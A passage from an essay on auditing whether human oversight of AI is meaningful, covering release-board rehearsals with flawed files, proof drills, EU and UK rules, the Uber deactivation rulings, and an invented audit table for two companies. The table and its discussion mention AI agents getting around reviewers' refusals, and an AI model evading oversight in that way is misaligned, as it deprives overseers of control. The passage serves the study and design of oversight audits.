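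At those rates, 100,000 approaches would include 4,000 unstable ones, and crews would abandon 120 of them. An airline that divided those 120 go-arounds by all approaches would get 0.12 per cent, which could mean that its pilots fly very well or that they ignore the policy. Dividing by the unstable approaches gives 3 per cent, which shows that they mostly ignore it.

Pilots may have reasons for that. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, found that pilots considered the criteria unrealistic. Going around is also risky, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in one go-around in ten. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that existing guidelines may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and propose new guidelines for trial. So the 3 per cent figure measures compliance with the policy, and some of the other 97 per cent of decisions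 were probably right.

The criteria also miss many dangerous landings. Just over half of the landings in which an aircraft ran off the runway followed a fully stable approach, so perfect compliance would not have prevented them.

Even so, Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, and they recommend that airlines set targets for compliance. These targets are harder to game than a quota for refusals, because crews gain nothing by abandoning stable approaches. But they could push crews into unnecessary go-arounds when an approach is only slightly unstable, so Blajev and Curtis also want airlines to look into every unstable approach that a crew continues, without punishing the crew.

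An AI company could use the same measure for models that cross a written safety threshold. It would list every crossing, whether it held the model until the safeguards passed, and the reasons for any exception. It should record those reasons before release, so that nobody can invent them afterwards. It would also need to list releases that caused serious harm without crossing the threshold, since they may mean the threshold is in the wrong place.

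There will be too few crossings to estimate a company's refusal rate precisely. If there were three and the company held the model each time, the 95 per cent interval for that rate would still run from 29 to 100 per cent. But an auditor can identify a single broken promise without statistics.

### Decisions too rare to seed

A release board that meets a few times a year can't review hundreds of planted cases, but it can review some in rehearsals. Pistillo and colleagues suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions, such as deploying a model or starting a large training run, and counting how many the decision-makers override. The tester could take the file from an old release, change one decisive fact, such as the result of a sabotage test, and present it as a new case.

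A few rehearsals with deliberately flawed files can provide more evidence than years of real decisions. A board that catches 90 per cent of bad releases would approve a flawed file one time in ten, while a board that approves everything would always approve it. One such approval therefore multiplies the odds that the board is ceremonial by ten, and two independent approvals multiply them by 100. The earlier calculation needed about 65 real releases without a veto to favour the ceremonial board by 20 to 1.

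The board should also receive test files without flaws, in case it has learned to refuse anything that looks like a test. If it gets five flawed and five unflawed files and refuses exactly the flawed ones, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a board that refused five of the ten at random would do this once in 252 tries.

A board that does well in rehearsals might still give in when a real launch is worth billions, because refusing an imaginary release has no consequences. Rehearsals therefore test a board's skill better than its willingness to refuse under pressure. Testers can make them more realistic by setting a deadline, having executives argue for the launch, and not telling the board it was a test until it has decided. Board members would have to agree in advance to receive some test files.

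It also matters who writes the file. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. Even so, if an AI system summarises the safety evidence for a board, at least some rehearsals should put the flaw in the underlying evidence and leave it out of the summary.

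An outside assessor could also examine real releases by testing the first version the team submitted and the final one, without knowing which is which. If the final version is no safer, the board's conditions probably achieved little. If it is safer, the assessor would still need to trace the improvement to a dated objection from the board.

An auditor can also pick one past decision and ask the company to reconstruct it. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed this "proof drill" for AI-influenced decisions in March 2026, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. The company would have a limited time, perhaps 72 hours to begin with, to produce a file with four parts:

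- a timestamped record of what the system received and produced, what people changed and what happened next
- the version of the system in use at the time, with its instructions, settings and approvals
- the main information behind the outcome and where it came from
- the person responsible for the review, the checks they made and the reasons for any later changes

For a release decision, this would mean the model version, the test results available on the day, the objections and the final decision. The auditor should choose the case, since a company would pick its best-documented one. Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap that the company should fix and test again, not as proof of wrongdoing. Passing doesn't prove good judgement, because a board can keep excellent records of a bad decision. But if a company can't show what its board knew when it approved a model, nobody can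 check whether the evidence influenced the decision.

### What regulators and courts look at

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the output, disregard it and stop the system. An inspector would therefore look at the controls, the instructions and the information on the screen. The article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or refusal rate, and it doesn't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

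In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor set a more demanding standard, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. To show that it meets this standard, an organisation would need evidence of results, such as a comparison of decisions made with and without the reviewer.

If no person was meaningfully involved in a decision, UK data protection law treats it as solely automated and gives the people affected extra safeguards. In ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator asks whether someone can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The regulator published draft guidance on this, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law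 firm Hogan Lovells expected a final version in the summer.

The ICO applies its test to each decision, not to the process as a whole. When it examined recruitment tools, most employers said their managers made the decisions. In one ICO case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. An overall override rate would hide this. If a manager rejected 5 of 20 green candidates and all 80 red ones, the override rate would be 5 per cent, even though nobody had properly considered 80 of the 100 candidates.

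The ICO's audit advice in *Human review* is more practical. The regulator expects organisations to log overrides with reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

A Dutch case shows what can happen when a company can't produce such evidence. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers it suspected of fraud, and the drivers asked how it had made the decisions. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, an Amsterdam court accepted in 2021 that people had made the decisions, because two members of Uber's risk team had to agree on each deactivation. In April 2023, the appeal court disagreed. Uber said its staff had investigated every case by hand, but the court found that it hadn't shown this to be much more than "a purely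 symbolic act".

In the Uber drivers' case, the lower court had looked at the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that it had made a difference. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers, and that there were no examples or figures showing that the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court ruled that Uber had wrongly refused to give information to three of the four drivers.

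The court gave some weight to the number of changed decisions, in that a record of them would have helped Uber. But Uber had to show that its review was real, and its failure to do so doesn't prove that its staff never read the files.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million on similar grounds, for automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*; Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The authority found that Uber had not provided adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

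These laws concern decisions about individuals or particular high-risk uses, and none sets a standard for an AI company's release board. They also allow weak review, because a reviewer with full authority who reads every file could still miss most of the bad ones.

### A one-page disclosure

An auditor could ask for most of this evidence on a single page. In the invented figures below, Companies M and N report the same number of vetoes, conditions and refused agent actions.

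| Evidence for the past year | Company M | Company N |
|---|---|---|
| **Model releases** | | |
| Submitted to the board | 12 | 12 |
| Vetoed | 1 | 1 |
| Approved with conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Conditioned releases that an outside assessor found safer than the first version | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Crossed a written safety threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Of those, released before the safeguards passed | 0 | 2 |
| Flawed files refused in rehearsals | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
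| Sound files refused in rehearsals | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Past decisions reconstructed within 72 hours | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Agent actions** | | |
| Sent to a person | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Bad seeds refused | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Sound seeds refused | 1 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Approvals judged mistaken in a blind second review | 1 of 500 | 9 of 500 |
| Refusals judged justified in a blind second review | 64 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
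| Approvals too fast for the reviewer to have read the request | 4% | 58% |
| Test refusals that the agent got around | 0 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Approved actions that later caused known damage | 2 | 17 |

The auditor should choose the seeds, draw the samples, write the rehearsal files and pick the decisions to reconstruct. The company can supply the other figures from its logs, and the auditor can check some of them.

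Company M's single veto now looks like the work of a careful board. The board held back all three models that crossed the threshold, and it refused most of the flawed files without refusing any sound ones. Company N released two models that its own rules should have held back, so its veto must have concerned something else. Most of N's 2,800 refusals of agent actions were mistakes, and its agents sometimes got around them.

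Real results will often be less consistent, and the rejection rate can then help find the problem. Suppose a third company's reviewers refuse 90 of 100 seeded bad actions and 2.8 per cent of all actions, but a blind second review finds nine mistakes in 500 approvals. These figures are inconsistent. Reviewers who caught 90 per cent of bad actions would refuse nine for every one they approved, so with nine mistakes in 500 approvals they would refuse about 14 per cent of all actions. The second reviewers may have been too strict. If a third person confirms their findings, the seeded actions are probably easier to catch than real ones, or the original reviewers have learned to recognise them.
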